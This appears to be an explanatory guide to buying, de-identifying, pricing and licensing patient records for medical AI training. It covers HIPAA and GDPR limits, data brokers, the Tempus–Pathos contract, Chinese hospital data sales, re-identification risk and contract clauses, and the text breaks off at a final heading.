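# Clinical Training Data for Medical AI: Buying, De-identifying and Checking Patient Records

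## What a developer buys when it buys clinical data

Clinical training data are the patient records, doctors' notes, medical images, test results and genetic data that developers use to train, tune or test medical AI models. These models learn from examples. A model trained on many thousands of chest X-rays, each paired with a radiologist's conclusion, can propose a conclusion for an X-ray that nobody has read. Developers buy or license the data from hospitals, laboratories, record-software firms and data brokers, usually with patients' names and other identifying details removed.

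Researchers rely heavily on a few public collections, but most models in research and in practice are trained on proprietary data, according to *Approaches to Developing Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets and Areas for Future Research* (2026), a literature review that the research organisation NORC wrote for ASPE, the planning office of the US health department. Hospitals created most of that data to treat patients and get paid, and much of the difficulty in trading it comes from this. The records describe real people, few of whom know of any sale, and staff wrote down what the ward or the billing office needed at the time.

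### One hospital visit, five records

Ruth Adler, an invented patient, is a 71-year-old retired teacher in an Iowa town of 3,000 people. She has scleroderma, an uncommon disease that hardens the skin and can scar the lungs. On 9 February 2025 she goes to a city hospital with a fever and shortness of breath, stays four nights, and goes home with antibiotics.

The hospital's billing office sends a claim to Medicare, the federal insurer for people aged 65 and over. The claim lists the dates, the procedures, the charges and a set of diagnosis codes from a standard catalogue, in which J18.9 means pneumonia with no organism specified. An insurer receives claims from every provider a patient visits, so Ruth's would cover her rheumatologist and her pharmacy as well as this stay. Developers value that breadth and train models on claims to predict cost or readmission. Drug companies use claims to count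 the people with a disease, see which medicines they take and for how long, and plan trials. However, a claim is poor evidence of how ill Ruth was.

The hospital's own chart holds coded diagnoses too, along with her age, sex, medicines and vital signs. Risk scores use this information to rank patients by their chance of a bad outcome. ASPE describes a typical model, IoHAN. Its developers represented each patient's history as a series of visits, turned the codes from each visit into lists of numbers, and trained the model to predict death, readmission and disease. The model also weighted the visits and codes so that a doctor could see which had affected the prediction most.

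Unlike the codes, the admitting doctor's note records that Ruth had been breathless for months before the fever, that she lives alone, and that the doctor first suspected a heart problem. NORC's reviewers say that free text like this holds some of the most valuable clinical information, but that it has gone largely unused because machines could not easily read it until recently. Language models, which learn to read and write from large amounts of text, can now read it more easily. Developers use notes to build systems that summarise charts or extract facts from them. Notes are also the most likely place to find a stray identifier, such as a daughter's name or the school where Ruth taught.

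A chest X-ray is of little use to developers of diagnostic models without the radiologist's report, because the model has to learn which findings go with which image.

Finally, the data includes laboratory results, such as a white-cell count or a blood culture, each with a time and a unit. Risk scores for sepsis or kidney failure depend on these results. Drug developers also depend on them, because a value measured before and after treatment is some evidence of whether the treatment worked. An outside laboratory that ran the tests will have its own copy of the results.

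### What US law protects, and where it stops

Within a week, several organisations have some part of Ruth's visit on file. Which of them may sell it depends mainly on the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). HIPAA covers protected health information, which is health information that identifies a person or that someone could reasonably use to identify one. Ruth's chart, laboratory report and hospital bill all qualify. In its guidance, the US health department (HHS) gives the example of a phone book. A name and number printed there are not protected, but the same name is protected when it appears alongside a record that the person attended a certain clinic.

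HIPAA's rules bind what it calls covered entities, which HHS lists as health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and health care providers that send standard transactions such as claims electronically. A company that handles protected information on behalf of one of these is a business associate. It must sign a contract that specifies the work, it may use the records only as that contract or the law allows, and it is directly liable for breaking some of the rules.

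HIPAA does not cover anyone else who holds health data. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, gives the example of a prescription list, which HIPAA protects at the pharmacy but not in the app where the customer looked for a coupon. The Federal Trade Commission had to rely on consumer protection law in 2023 when it fined one such company, GoodRx, $1.5 million for passing users' prescriptions and health conditions to Facebook and Google. A pending bill, the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, would have HHS write privacy and security rules for health apps, wearable devices and similar products.

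A covered entity or its business associate needs Ruth's authorization to sell her identifiable chart. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) makes exceptions, such as for research in which the seller recovers only the cost of preparing and sending the data. A hospital may also de-identify its protected records, or have a business associate do it, even if the hospital won't use the result itself. It can meet the legal standard either by removing a fixed list of identifiers or by getting an expert's finding that the risk of recognition is very small. HIPAA's privacy requirements then no longer apply, so HIPAA doesn't limit who buys the records, for what purpose, or how many times they are transferred, and it doesn't require Ruth's authorization.

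HHS describes the remaining risk of identifying someone from such records as very small but "not zero". The exemption is a deliberate trade-off. *Not So Private* (Tovino, 2022) describes many American health laws as restricting identifiable data and supporting the use of de-identified data, so that researchers can produce useful statistics with little or no harm to the people whose data they use. How good this trade-off is depends on how small the risk is, which can change as outsiders gather more data to match against the records.

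The eCFR, the government's online edition of the rule, listed no amendment to the de-identification section after June 2013 in its text current to July 2026 (*Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*). HHS has since issued a wider revision of the Privacy Rule, which Hughes (2026) reported in November in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*. A buyer should therefore work from the current text rather than a handbook.

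In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly any organisation that handles information about an identifiable person, whatever kind of institution it is. Records fall outside it only if they are anonymous, meaning that nobody has a means of tracing them to that person that is reasonably likely to be used. Records that replace the patient's name with a code have therefore usually remained covered, although *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reported a proposal to treat them as outside the law for an organisation that cannot identify the patient.

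### From the hospital to the developer

*A Policy and Practice Review of Consumer Protections* (Rahimzadeh, 2021) traces how American hospital records reach the market under these rules. A hospital wants to measure the quality and safety of its care, which means combining records from software systems that do not exchange data well. It hires an aggregation company as its business associate and sends it identifiable records. The company merges them with other hospitals' records and returns its analyses. Under the same agreement, it also de-identifies the merged records and sells them, along with any trend analyses, for its own profit. No step requires the patients' authorization, and patients often do not know that the company exists.

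Rahimzadeh objects that patients carry the risk of being recognised but have little chance to share directly in the proceeds, while the hospital has no duty to use the analyses to improve care. She points to one remedy, the right of patients to ask a hospital for an accounting of whom it has given their records to. This is probably weaker than it sounds, because the accounting leaves out disclosures for "health care operations". The federal rules count creating de-identified data among those operations, so Ruth's accounting could easily omit the transfer that led to the sale.

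Eight parties can have a hand in Ruth's records before a model built on them reaches another patient.

| Party | Part in the chain | Usual position under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Ruth, whom the records describe | Has rights over identifiable records, none over de-identified ones |
| Hospital | Writes the chart and note, takes the X-ray, sends the claim | Covered entity |
| Record-software firm | Supplies the system that stores the chart | Business associate |
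| Laboratory | Runs the blood tests and keeps a copy | Covered entity, if it bills electronically |
| Data broker | Collects records from many sources, then sells or licenses them | Business associate while it works for a hospital; otherwise often outside |
| Marketplace | Lists datasets from many sellers and arranges access | Usually outside, if it offers only de-identified data |
| Developer | Trains the model | Outside as a buyer of de-identified data; business associate if its product later handles a hospital's identifiable records |
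| Deploying hospital | Runs the model on its own patients | Covered entity |

One company can play several of these roles. An aggregator such as the one Rahimzadeh describes is a business associate when it cleans a hospital's records and a broker when it sells them. The record-software firms matter because of their size. Epic Systems, whose patient portal is called MyChart, says it has over 305 million patient charts (The Markup, *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out of sharing*, 2026).

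The reporter who wrote that article, Alex Rosenblat, spent a year registering as a patient at 25 clinics and hospitals in seven states to see what she could refuse. At University Hospitals in Ohio, the terms allowed the hospital to share her data through Epic's exchange network and a regional nonprofit exchange. They also gave the hospital ownership of any photograph, audio or video it took of her, for any lawful purpose. Learning how to opt out took her 26 steps, a notary and a flight to Las Vegas, and the hospital still would not follow its own policy on refusing recordings. She singled this hospital out, so it may not be typical. The two exchanges move identifiable records between institutions, which is different from selling data to AI developers. But opting out still does not stop the sale of a patient's de-identified chart, because HIPAA gives her no say in it.

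### Two questions about Ruth's record

Suppose a developer has Ruth's record without her name, address or record number. Someone might still be able to recognise her from it. The record might show that she is a woman of 71 from a small town in Iowa who has scleroderma and was admitted to hospital on 9 February 2025. Each of these details is a quasi-identifier, which identifies no one by itself but may do so in combination with others. Hundreds of women in the county are about her age, but perhaps only one of them has scleroderma and went into hospital that week. A neighbour who knew that much could pick out the record and read everything else in it, including what she told the doctor about living alone. Linking a de-identified record back to the patient is called re-identification.

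Whether a model built on records like Ruth's will be right for other patients depends first on the label, the answer the model learns to predict. A developer who wants a pneumonia detector might pair Ruth's X-ray with the code J18.9. But if the radiologist saw shadows at the base of both lungs and wrote that they could be infection or old scarring, and the blood culture grew nothing, the code may be the wrong label, even though it was good enough for billing. A model that sees enough such cases will learn to call the scars of scleroderma pneumonia. Developers can pay clinicians to relabel the images, which ASPE describes as slow and costly work. Experts train the annotators, the team agrees on a coding scheme, and someone checks a sample of the results against expert answers.

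The developer needs the data's provenance to find out which kind of label it has bought. Provenance is the documented history of who recorded the data, for what purpose, and how others later obtained, changed and labelled them. It would show, for example, that a billing coder chose J18.9 after Ruth had gone home. Even public datasets often lack this history. Of the 27 in NORC's review, 10 came with documentation of how they were built and seven with documentation of how they were labelled. For a proprietary dataset, the buyer has to ask the seller.

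Ruth is in the dataset because she was ill enough to go to the city for care and was able to get there. Neighbours with milder pneumonia saw the nurse at the local clinic, and the broker never received their records. If the clinic then uses the model on them, the model will have been trained on few patients like them. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the patients in a dataset differ from those on whom the model will be used. The public collections have a similar bias. NORC found that they come largely from specialty care and well-resourced academic hospitals, and the best known, MIMIC, consists mainly of records from one medical centre in Boston.

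A change that helps with one of these questions can hurt the other. HHS accepts that de-identification loses information and may make the records less useful. Reducing Ruth's admission date to the year 2025 would make it harder for her neighbour to find her, but the model could not learn from her record that pneumonia is more common in February than in July.

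## Finding and pricing a dataset

Suppose a developer wants the records of several thousand patients like Ruth, older people with scarred lungs who went into hospital with suspected pneumonia. Each record should include an X-ray, a radiologist's report and some account of what happened afterwards. No general catalogue lists such records with prices, so the developer has to approach sellers one by one. What each seller can offer depends largely on how it got the records.

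### Who sells

A hospital can license its own archive. Mayo Clinic does this through Mayo Clinic Platform, which lets outside companies work on de-identified records inside computing systems that Mayo controls. Records from one hospital tend to be detailed and fairly consistent, but they often stop when the patient goes home or changes hospital. Hospitals can also license their records together. A group of American health systems set up a company, Truveta, to pool and license their de-identified records. Such a pool should hold many more patients with an uncommon disease such as scleroderma than any one member does, although members may code the same illness differently.

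Data brokers buy records from other companies. In Canada, the broker IQVIA has obtained records from firms that supply software to family doctors. These records include patients who had pneumonia but never went to a hospital. A developer who buys from the broker may find it hard to ask what an entry meant, because there are two companies between the developer and the doctor who wrote it. Protege, a marketplace for AI training data, arranges licences between data owners and developers. This saves a developer from negotiating with every hospital, but the developer still needs to learn which institution each record came from.

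Laboratory firms collect records through paid medical work. Tempus, a Chicago company, sequences tumours and tests people for inherited risk of disease. Doctors order the tests, and Tempus keeps the results along with clinical records from the doctors' systems. It licenses de-identified copies, mostly to drug companies. Tempus (2026) reported 2025 revenue of $955.4 million from testing and $316.4 million from its data and applications business, which includes products such as software that matches patients to clinical trials. Data licensing alone grew by 38% that year. It also reported that more than 70 customers signed data agreements in 2025, including AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Novartis.

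Data and applications revenue has continued to grow, reaching $87.0 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Q1 Earnings 2026*, a letter to investors from the company's founder and chief executive (Lefkofsky, 2026). His next letter, *Q2 Earnings 2026*, reported revenue of $93.2 million for the second quarter and said the company held more than 50 million patient records. The gross margin on data and applications was 70%, against 63% on testing, probably because insurers and patients have already paid for much of the data collection.

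Not all of Tempus's growth shows what independent customers will pay, because $65.3 million of the 2025 revenue came from related parties (businesses with ties of ownership or management to Tempus), up from $4.5 million in 2024. Without related parties, data and applications revenue rose by only about 6%, from $237.1 million to $251.2 million. That comparison somewhat understates growth, since a one-off effect of a share arrangement with AstraZeneca raised the 2024 total.

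### The Tempus and Pathos contract

One of Tempus's related-party deals is also among the few data contracts with a public price per record. On 22 October 2026, Tempus signed a five-year agreement with Pathos AI, a drug developer. EconoTimes' *Tempus Sets $55 Million Ceiling for Pathos Neurology Data Contract* (2026) gives the terms from Tempus's Form 8-K, which American listed companies use to report important events to the securities regulator.

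Tempus will deliver and license records to Pathos for people with Alzheimer's disease and certain other neurological conditions. Pathos pays $100 for each record delivered, up to $50 million. It pays another $5 million to have access to updates, which add later events to records it already has. The contract sets a pace of 100,000 records a year and a goal of 500,000 in total.

Tempus has promised only "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach that goal, a standard phrase that obliges a seller to try as a sensible business would but doesn't guarantee the result. Its testing business is mainly in cancer and inherited disease, so many of the neurology records will presumably have to come from the roughly 7,000 health care providers whose systems connect to it. It is hard to know in advance how many of those providers' patients will qualify.

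Pathos does not pay for records that never arrive, so it bears only part of the cost of a shortfall. The costs below assume that it owes the whole $5 million for updates however many records Tempus delivers.

| Records delivered | Record fees | Updates | Total | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (the goal) | $50 million | $5 million | $55 million | $110 |
| 250,000 (half) | $25 million | $5 million | $30 million | $120 |
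| 100,000 (one year's pace) | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million | $150 |

At half delivery each record costs only 9% more, but the scientific loss could be much larger. If one patient in a hundred has the form of dementia that a Pathos project is studying, full delivery would provide 5,000 such patients and half delivery 2,500. The buyer might not be able to find the other 2,500 elsewhere with the money saved on the missing records. A buyer who needs a minimum number of patients with a particular condition should negotiate for that number, because a low price per record doesn't guarantee it.

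At $100 per record, Tempus would reach the $50 million fee limit at exactly the goal of 500,000 records and earn no more fees for records beyond that.

Pathos also gets partial exclusivity. Tempus may not license the same records to most other parties until 18 months after the later of the record's first delivery and 22 October 2027. A record that Pathos receives on 22 December 2026 is therefore restricted until 22 April 2029, a period of 28 months, while one that arrives in 2029 is restricted for 18 months. The early records are protected for longer, perhaps because Pathos will need time to build anything useful from a small first batch.

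As exceptions to this rule, Tempus may license the records to Pathos itself, to the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb and to certain subcontractors. In a side letter, Tempus agreed that Pathos could sublicense the records, and an analysis tool that comes with them, to Bristol Myers Squibb. The $100 therefore covers the tool and use by a second, much larger company. Pathos plans to use its own platform, Foundry, to study hypotheses about disease and to help plan clinical trials.

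The $100 price may not reflect the market. Tempus and Pathos have executives and shareholders in common, so a committee of Tempus directors with no interest in the deal had to approve it. The committee's approval gives Tempus's other shareholders some protection, but it doesn't show that an unrelated company would have got the same terms. The price may also make sense only alongside the two companies' other dealings.

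### What Chinese hospitals charge

Hospitals in China have begun to sell records through state-backed data exchanges, and some of their prices are public. Caixin's *Chinese Hospitals Are Selling Patient Data to Fuel the AI Boom* (2026) reports that a local company, Shandong Shanke Zhixin Technology, paid 30,000 yuan ($4,399) for liver-disease records from the First Affiliated Hospital of Shandong First Medical University, the first sale of medical data in Shandong province. According to the summary published with the article, the dataset contains over 1,000 de-identified histories of people with liver failure who needed transplants. That is less than $4.40 a history, about a twenty-fifth of what Pathos pays at full delivery.

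The buyer, Shanke Zhixin, was training a model to help diagnose liver disease. Its open-source training data contained too few unusual cases, and the model kept flagging disease in people who did not have it. According to Caixin, Xing Lumin, who had been salvaging the hospital's dormant data since 2023, arranged the sale of records that could fill the gap. Xing also found that the hospital could sell its foot-traffic logs to security companies.

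The exchanges use a common process for these sales. A hospital packages its raw records as a product and submits it for legal review and registration as an asset, and the exchange then lists it. A 2024 plan by the National Data Administration and 16 other agencies is behind these sales. It aims to draw economic value from data in 12 sectors, including health care. Local governments have since set their own targets. The city of Wenzhou wants 45 medical datasets listed and ten sold by the end of the year.

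The datasets hospitals offer vary a good deal. Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing sold 2,550 records of patients who had received carotid artery stents, for developing medical devices. A county hospital in Fujian sold a database covering neurology, cardiology and geriatrics for over 450,000 yuan (roughly $66,000). Shenzhen People's Hospital has a dataset on older patients that starts in 2015 and includes imaging, laboratory results and text that AI has sorted into fields. The city's maternity hospital lists prenatal ultrasound images from 2010 to 2012. A developer would want to check whether images that old resemble those from its customers' current machines.

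Sellers complain that patient data is hard to profit from. Old records need expensive cleaning and annotation before a developer can train on them, and uncleaned data sells for little. One person in the industry told Caixin that unprepared data is like a half-finished apartment. If the sellers are right, the Shandong price may not have covered the hospital's preparation costs. The hospital may also have had reasons other than profit for a first sale made under an official push to trade data, so $4.40 is probably a weak bargaining point for buyers elsewhere.

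A buyer of Chinese patient records also has to check whether they are de-identified or anonymised. De-identified records cannot identify a patient without additional information, such as a master key that ties each random code to an identity number. The law still treats them as personal information and requires the patient's informed consent. Only anonymised records, which nobody can link with other data to identify the patient, are exempt. De-identified records are more valuable because the key lets a hospital trace a patient again during a drug trial, but hospitals are unsure how to get fresh consent from people they treated years ago. Beijing has published trial specifications for anonymising health data, but these are local recommendations, not national law. The lawyer Chen Shuang warned Caixin that hospitals following them could still face compliance problems later.

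### How little of the market is visible

The Pathos and Shandong prices are unusual because they are public. Beijing Tongren Hospital sold an eye-disease dataset to Bayer and the Chinese drug maker Hengrui for an undisclosed sum. Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital would not give a price for its data on a radioactive treatment for liver cancer, though one of its directors, Li Dong, said the price reflected "the market value of high-quality specialty data". Caixin puts such deals at tens of thousands to millions of yuan, a range too wide to be useful for budgeting.

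American sellers disclose more about total amounts than about contract terms. Tempus names its large customers and publishes its revenue, but readers can't use these to calculate what AstraZeneca pays per patient record. Tempus's cancer contract with Bristol Myers Squibb includes $137.5 million in fixed payments through the end of 2031, but it covers services as well as data, so even a reader who knew the number of records couldn't calculate a reliable price for each.

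Announced contract values also tend to be maximums. The Pathos deal is worth $55 million only if everything is delivered. Tempus reported $1.1 billion in remaining contract value at the end of 2025, which assumes that customers take up every option and none ends a contract early. A developer weighing quotes should compare what the customer must pay if delivery falls short or the contract ends early.

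### What raises the price

Even if public prices are a poor guide, a buyer can work out what it is paying for, such as linkage between records. A hospital's chart stops when a Medicare patient goes home, but her insurance claims continue. A data company can join the two without exchanging her name by using a linkage token, a coded string that each source makes from her identifiers in the same way. The joined record is worth more than the separate records because it can show, for example, that a woman the hospital sent home with antibiotics was in another hospital three weeks later.

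That second admission is an outcome, which is what most buyers of medical data want to predict. A record that ends at discharge can teach a model what doctors thought, but it is poor evidence of whether they were right. Pathos's $5 million for updates gives a rough price for later information of $10 a record at full delivery, a tenth of the basic fee. This is probably a bargain for a buyer who studies Alzheimer's disease, because the important changes take years to appear.

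Expert labels cost money because experts charge for their time. If a radiologist charges $200 an hour and takes three minutes to look at a chest X-ray and record a finding, one reading costs $10 and two independent readings cost $20. Labelling 1,000 X-rays this way would cost $20,000, more than four times what Shanke Zhixin paid for its whole dataset, and that excludes the cost of settling cases where the two readers disagreed. A developer should add the cost of labelling to the price of unlabelled records before comparing them with labelled ones.

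A rare record is worth more to a buyer who needs it, but little more to anyone else. Every hospital has records of common pneumonia, so sellers compete. Very few have records of pneumonia in people with scleroderma, and a company whose model mistakes these patients' lung scars for infection can't fix the fault with another 100,000 ordinary X-rays. Shanke Zhixin was in this position with liver disease but paid very little, which suggests that rarity raises the price only if the seller knows how much the buyer needs the records or has other buyers waiting.

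Exclusivity is the one item that costs the seller nothing to produce, but the seller may lose sales by granting it. If Tempus promises to keep a record from other customers for 18 months, it gives up the copies it might have sold in that time. A developer who only needs records to train a pneumonia detector has little reason to pay for exclusivity, but a drug company may have a good reason if its rivals could find the same promising group of patients in the same data.

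### What the pricing encourages

When a contract pays by the record, the seller earns more by delivering more records, including ones that contain little information. A patient whose chart mentions possible dementia once, in a note from an emergency visit, might count the same as someone with ten years of memory-clinic visits. In a contract like the one with Pathos, the quality of the data therefore depends largely on the definition of an eligible record. Official sales targets such as Wenzhou's could have a similar effect, since a hospital under pressure to list a dataset may list whatever is easiest to package.

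Duplicate records can also inflate the patient count. If a patient has charts at two hospitals, a seller who has not linked them may count that patient twice. The developer would then pay twice for the same patient, and might also put one copy in the training data and the other in the test data, which would make the model look better than it is.

Features that raise the price of a record, such as Ruth's rare disease and exact admission date, also make her easier to recognise. Joining her claims to her chart adds more dates and places for someone to match. Adding next year's events to her record also creates a risk, because the seller must keep a lasting code that shows which record is hers, and anyone who can reverse that code can find her.

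The sale of a dataset can narrow the search for a patient before anyone opens a file. For the Shandong dataset, the public knows the hospital, the disease and the approximate number of patients. Someone who knows that a colleague was waiting for a liver transplant at that hospital could guess, with a fair chance of being right, that the colleague's history is among the 1,000 or so in the dataset. Whether anyone can be recognised from the records depends on what details remain in them.

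Exclusivity can also hinder checks on safety. If Tempus isn't allowed to license the same records to others for 18 months or more, an independent team that doubted a result from Pathos might have to test it on different patients. That would be a good test, but it wouldn't show whether the original analysis contained a mistake.

### What to ask before paying

A developer can settle many of these matters by asking for a random sample and a table of counts before it agrees a price. The sample should be random according to a rule that the buyer sets, because a seller who picks the examples will naturally pick good ones. The counts should answer at least the following questions:

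- How many different patients are there, as opposed to records, and how did the seller find duplicates?
- How many patients have every item the model needs, and not merely one of them?
- Which institutions did the records come from, in which years, and how many patients did each supply? (This is also the first clue to which patients are missing.)
- How long after the first event does the record continue, and for what share of patients does the seller know the outcome?
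- Who assigned the labels, and from what evidence?
- Under which contract, consent or legal finding did each supplier pass on its records, and may the seller show it?
- Who else has a copy, and how many eligible records did the seller deliver to its customers last year?

The second question is the most likely to change the price. Lefkofsky says that Tempus trained its latest model on 2.5 million patient records, with more than 250 million pages of notes, 450,000 digitised images and 500,000 genetic sequences. That averages about 100 pages of notes per patient, but at most 18% of the patients could have an image and at most 20% a sequence. Fewer still may have notes, an image and a sequence. The collection is very large, but a buyer who needs all three kinds of data could look at the figure of 2.5 million and badly overestimate how many records they can use.

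Dividing the price by the share of usable records makes offers easier to compare. Suppose the developer with the pneumonia model gets a quote of $110 a record, the same as Pathos's cost at full delivery. In the sample, 60% of patients have both an X-ray and a radiologist's report, and the seller knows what happened after discharge for 70% of those. That leaves 42% of the records with all three items, so each usable record costs about $262. A rival offer at $200 a record, with all three items for 90% of patients, would be cheaper at about $222 per usable record.

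Some sellers won't release a sample before signing, and others will show it only inside their own systems. In either case, the developer can ask to pay for a small first delivery, run the same counts on it, and commit to the rest only if the results are satisfactory.

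## Agreeing the licence and the form of access

Once the developer of the pneumonia model has chosen a dataset and agreed a price, it still has to settle with the seller where the records will be kept while it works on them, and what it may do with the records and the model it trains on them.

### Where the records stay

The simplest arrangement is a delivered copy, where the seller sends the files and the developer keeps them on its own computers. The developer's engineers can open any record, send doubtful X-rays to a radiologist for relabelling, train several models, and rerun an analysis three years later on exactly the same files. The seller sees none of this and can control how the files are used only through the developer's promises, any right it has to inspect, and the threat of a lawsuit. Every copy also adds a place from which someone can steal the records.

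A seller that wants more control can keep the records on its own system and let the developer log in, as Mayo Clinic Platform does. The seller can then record every query, block downloads and review whatever the developer wants to take away. A table of results takes minutes to review, but a trained model is much harder, because it may contain millions of numbers and nobody can tell by reading them whether they reveal a patient. Before work starts, the two sides should agree what test a model must pass for the developer to take it away.

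Working inside the seller's system also makes results harder to reproduce. If the seller refreshes its records every month, the developer may get a different answer a year later and not know whether the data or its code caused the difference. The developer can ask the seller to keep a dated snapshot and to let an auditor or regulator rerun the analysis. It should also ask what computing will cost, since it can't take its work to a cheaper supplier.

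Federated learning trains a model on hospitals' records while the records stay at the hospitals. The developer gives each hospital a copy of the model. A computer there trains the copy on local records and returns only the changed parameters, the numbers that determine the model's predictions. A coordinator averages them, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends the averaged model back for another round. If a hospital with 3,000 X-rays returns 0.20 for a parameter and one with 1,000 returns 0.40, the new value is (3,000 × 0.20 + 1,000 × 0.40) ÷ 4,000, or 0.25. Training usually takes many rounds.

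Each hospital keeps its records and can withdraw from later rounds, but the developer cannot read the records used for training. If one hospital reports a blood test in different units, or labels old scars as pneumonia, the developer may notice only that the model does badly there. The developer has to write its checks as programs and rely on local staff to run them and explain the results. It can reproduce the model only if every hospital has kept the same records and is willing to take part again. The contract still needs rules on who may see the returned parameters, because they can reveal something about patients.

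### What the clauses have to settle

Whatever the form of access, the licence's permitted purposes should cover everything the developer plans to do with the data. Licences often permit "research", which is risky because a developer may train a model and then learn that the seller does not regard a commercial product as research. If the developer intends to submit the model to a regulator and sell it, the licence should permit both.

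A right to analyse records may not include a right to train on them. *Key Contractual Considerations for Health AI and Hospital Collaborations*, a guide from the law firm Foley & Lardner, warns that the services an AI company agrees to provide to a hospital often leave out product development, including making training data. The hospital may also assume that the model is for its own use, while the company plans to supply it to every customer.

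Ownership of the trained model needs the same care. The University of Chicago sent patient records to Google in 2016 under an agreement that became public through a lawsuit. *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), decided by the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, quotes several of the agreement's definitions. The "Trained Model" was the set of parameters Google obtained by training on the records, "Predictions" were a model's outputs, and "Model Software" was what Google used to train the model and compute the predictions. The University received a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to the trained models and predictions, but only for "internal non-commercial research purposes".

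The parties to the lawsuit disagreed about what this gave the University, and the judge could not tell. On a literal reading, the University had a right to the parameters but not to the software needed to use them. It is also unclear whether its doctors could have used the model in ordinary care. A hospital that expects to use a model on its own patients should have that right written into the licence and ask for a working version.

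The sublicensing terms determine who else can get the records. Pathos can pass Tempus's neurology records to Bristol Myers Squibb because a side letter allows it. The original hospital has no contract with these further recipients, so the licence should name them and bind them to the same terms. Even if the licence bans sublicensing, another company may get the data by buying the developer. Foley & Lardner suggests that hospitals ask for notice of a change of ownership, or a right to end the contract.

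Joining the records to other data can undo the de-identification that made them lawful to sell. When an expert finds that the risk of recognising patients is very small, that finding applies to a particular recipient and the other information reasonably available. It may no longer hold if the developer later adds insurance claims or phone locations. The licence should list the datasets that the developer may join to the records and require a new finding before the developer adds another.

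A ban on re-identification matters because HIPAA no longer binds the buyer once the records are properly de-identified. The ban should cover everyone who receives the records and require them to report any patient they recognise by accident. It should make an exception for agreed tests, with results sent to the seller, so that the developer can still check how easily someone could recognise patients.

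A seller with an audit right may find nothing to inspect unless the licence also requires the developer to keep records. A useful record lists who has opened the data, which version they used and which models they trained on it. If the seller delivers a copy of the data, it still has to trust the developer to keep the record complete, because it can't see any further copies that the record leaves out.

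It is easy to overlook who pays if something goes wrong. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* notes that software contracts often cap liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. The firm's other guide describes companies offering hospitals free or cheap trials in exchange for data. A hospital that accepts both terms could receive almost no compensation for a serious privacy breach. The developer, meanwhile, risks training on records that the seller had no right to supply. It should ask the seller to guarantee that right in writing and to cover the cost if the guarantee is false.

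### Why deleting the data leaves the model as it was

Many licences require the developer to return or destroy the data when the contract ends. This does not change a model the developer has already trained. Suppose a very simple model predicts a patient's white-cell count by averaging the counts of five past patients (8, 9, 10, 11 and 22), which gives 12. The model still predicts 12 after the developer deletes all five records.

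Someone who knows the other four counts, which add up to 38, can still recover the fifth patient's value too. They multiply the model's prediction of 12 by five and subtract 38 to get 22. Removing that patient from the model would mean changing the prediction to 9.5, the average of the other four counts, but the developer needs some of the deleted records to calculate it.

Real models are harder to correct. During training, a program adjusts the parameters after each small batch of records, and every adjustment depends on the earlier ones. No single parameter holds Ruth's record, and nobody can simply subtract its effect. The reliable way to remove it is to retrain the model without her record, which requires the remaining data and roughly the original amount of computing. Researchers have developed quicker methods, called machine unlearning, but it is difficult to verify that these have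 removed all of a record's influence.

The contract therefore needs a separate rule for the model. It can let the developer keep the model, forbid further training on the data, or require the developer to destroy the model too. Foley & Lardner warns companies not to assume that a model is no longer tied to the data once training ends, since courts and regulators may disagree if the model still reflects sensitive patient information. In a 2022 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the diet company WW to destroy algorithms it had derived from data collected illegally from children.

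### "Improving services", rewritten

Foley & Lardner singles out "improving services" and "analytics purposes" as wording that causes trouble. A typical clause of this kind, invented here, might read:

> The Vendor may use Customer Data for analytics purposes and for improving its services.

This might cover fixing a fault in the hospital's own software, training a model for sale to other hospitals, or both. It does not specify whether the data are identifiable, or for how long the Vendor may use them. For the pneumonia model, a more precise version might be:

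> 1. The Hospital authorises the Vendor to de-identify the chest X-rays and radiology reports listed in Schedule A. The Vendor shall obtain an expert's written finding under 45 CFR 164.514(b)(1) and give the Hospital a copy.
> 2. The Vendor may use the de-identified data only to train and test its pneumonia-detection model. It may supply that model to other customers.
> 3. The Vendor shall not disclose the de-identified data to anyone else, join them to other data about individuals, or try to identify any person.
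> 4. Within 60 days after this agreement ends, the Vendor shall delete the data and certify the deletion. It may keep and supply any version of the model that it finished training before the end date, and may build later versions from it.
> 5. If the Vendor trains a model in breach of clause 2 or 3, it shall stop using that model and destroy it.

Both sides give something up. The Vendor can't use the X-rays for a lung-cancer model without another negotiation, and the Hospital accepts that its competitors may use a model trained on its patients' data. The last part of clause 4 is included because developers often start a new version from the old parameters. Without that wording, the parties could argue for years about whether version 3 still used the Hospital's data. A hospital can strike it out, but should expect to pay more, or to receive less for its records.

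### Who can give permission

Clause 1 is necessary because a vendor acting as a hospital's business associate may de-identify the records for itself only if its business associate agreement allows it. Foley & Lardner points out that the vendor may have one contract that allows de-identification and another that forbids it. The business associate agreement usually governs, because it typically contains a sentence giving it priority for protected health information. A developer that buys from such a vendor should ask to see both contracts.

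HIPAA also has an intermediate category, the limited data set, which a hospital can share for research without patients' authorization. The hospital must remove names, street addresses, record numbers and certain other identifiers, but it can keep town, ZIP code and exact dates. Ruth's data would still include most of the details her neighbour would need to find her.

The recipient has to sign a data use agreement in return. It must promise to use the data only as agreed, protect them, report any other use it discovers, hold its agents to the same restrictions, and not identify or contact anyone in the data. The law relies on these promises for much of the protection that de-identified data get from having details removed.

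HIPAA's limit on sales also applies to limited data sets, so a hospital that wants to receive more than its costs, in money or in kind, needs each patient's authorization. Properly de-identified data are exempt from this limit, but McDermott Will & Emery's *Data Rights Between Health Systems and Affiliated Universities* notes that deals to share revenue from them must still comply with the Anti-Kickback Statute and the Stark Law, which restrict payments connected with patient referrals. For example, a laboratory that paid a hospital far above the market price for data might be rewarding the hospital for sending it tests.

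Patients who object to having no say in the sale of their de-identified records, and no share of the money, have mostly had to go to court.

### Dinerstein v. Google

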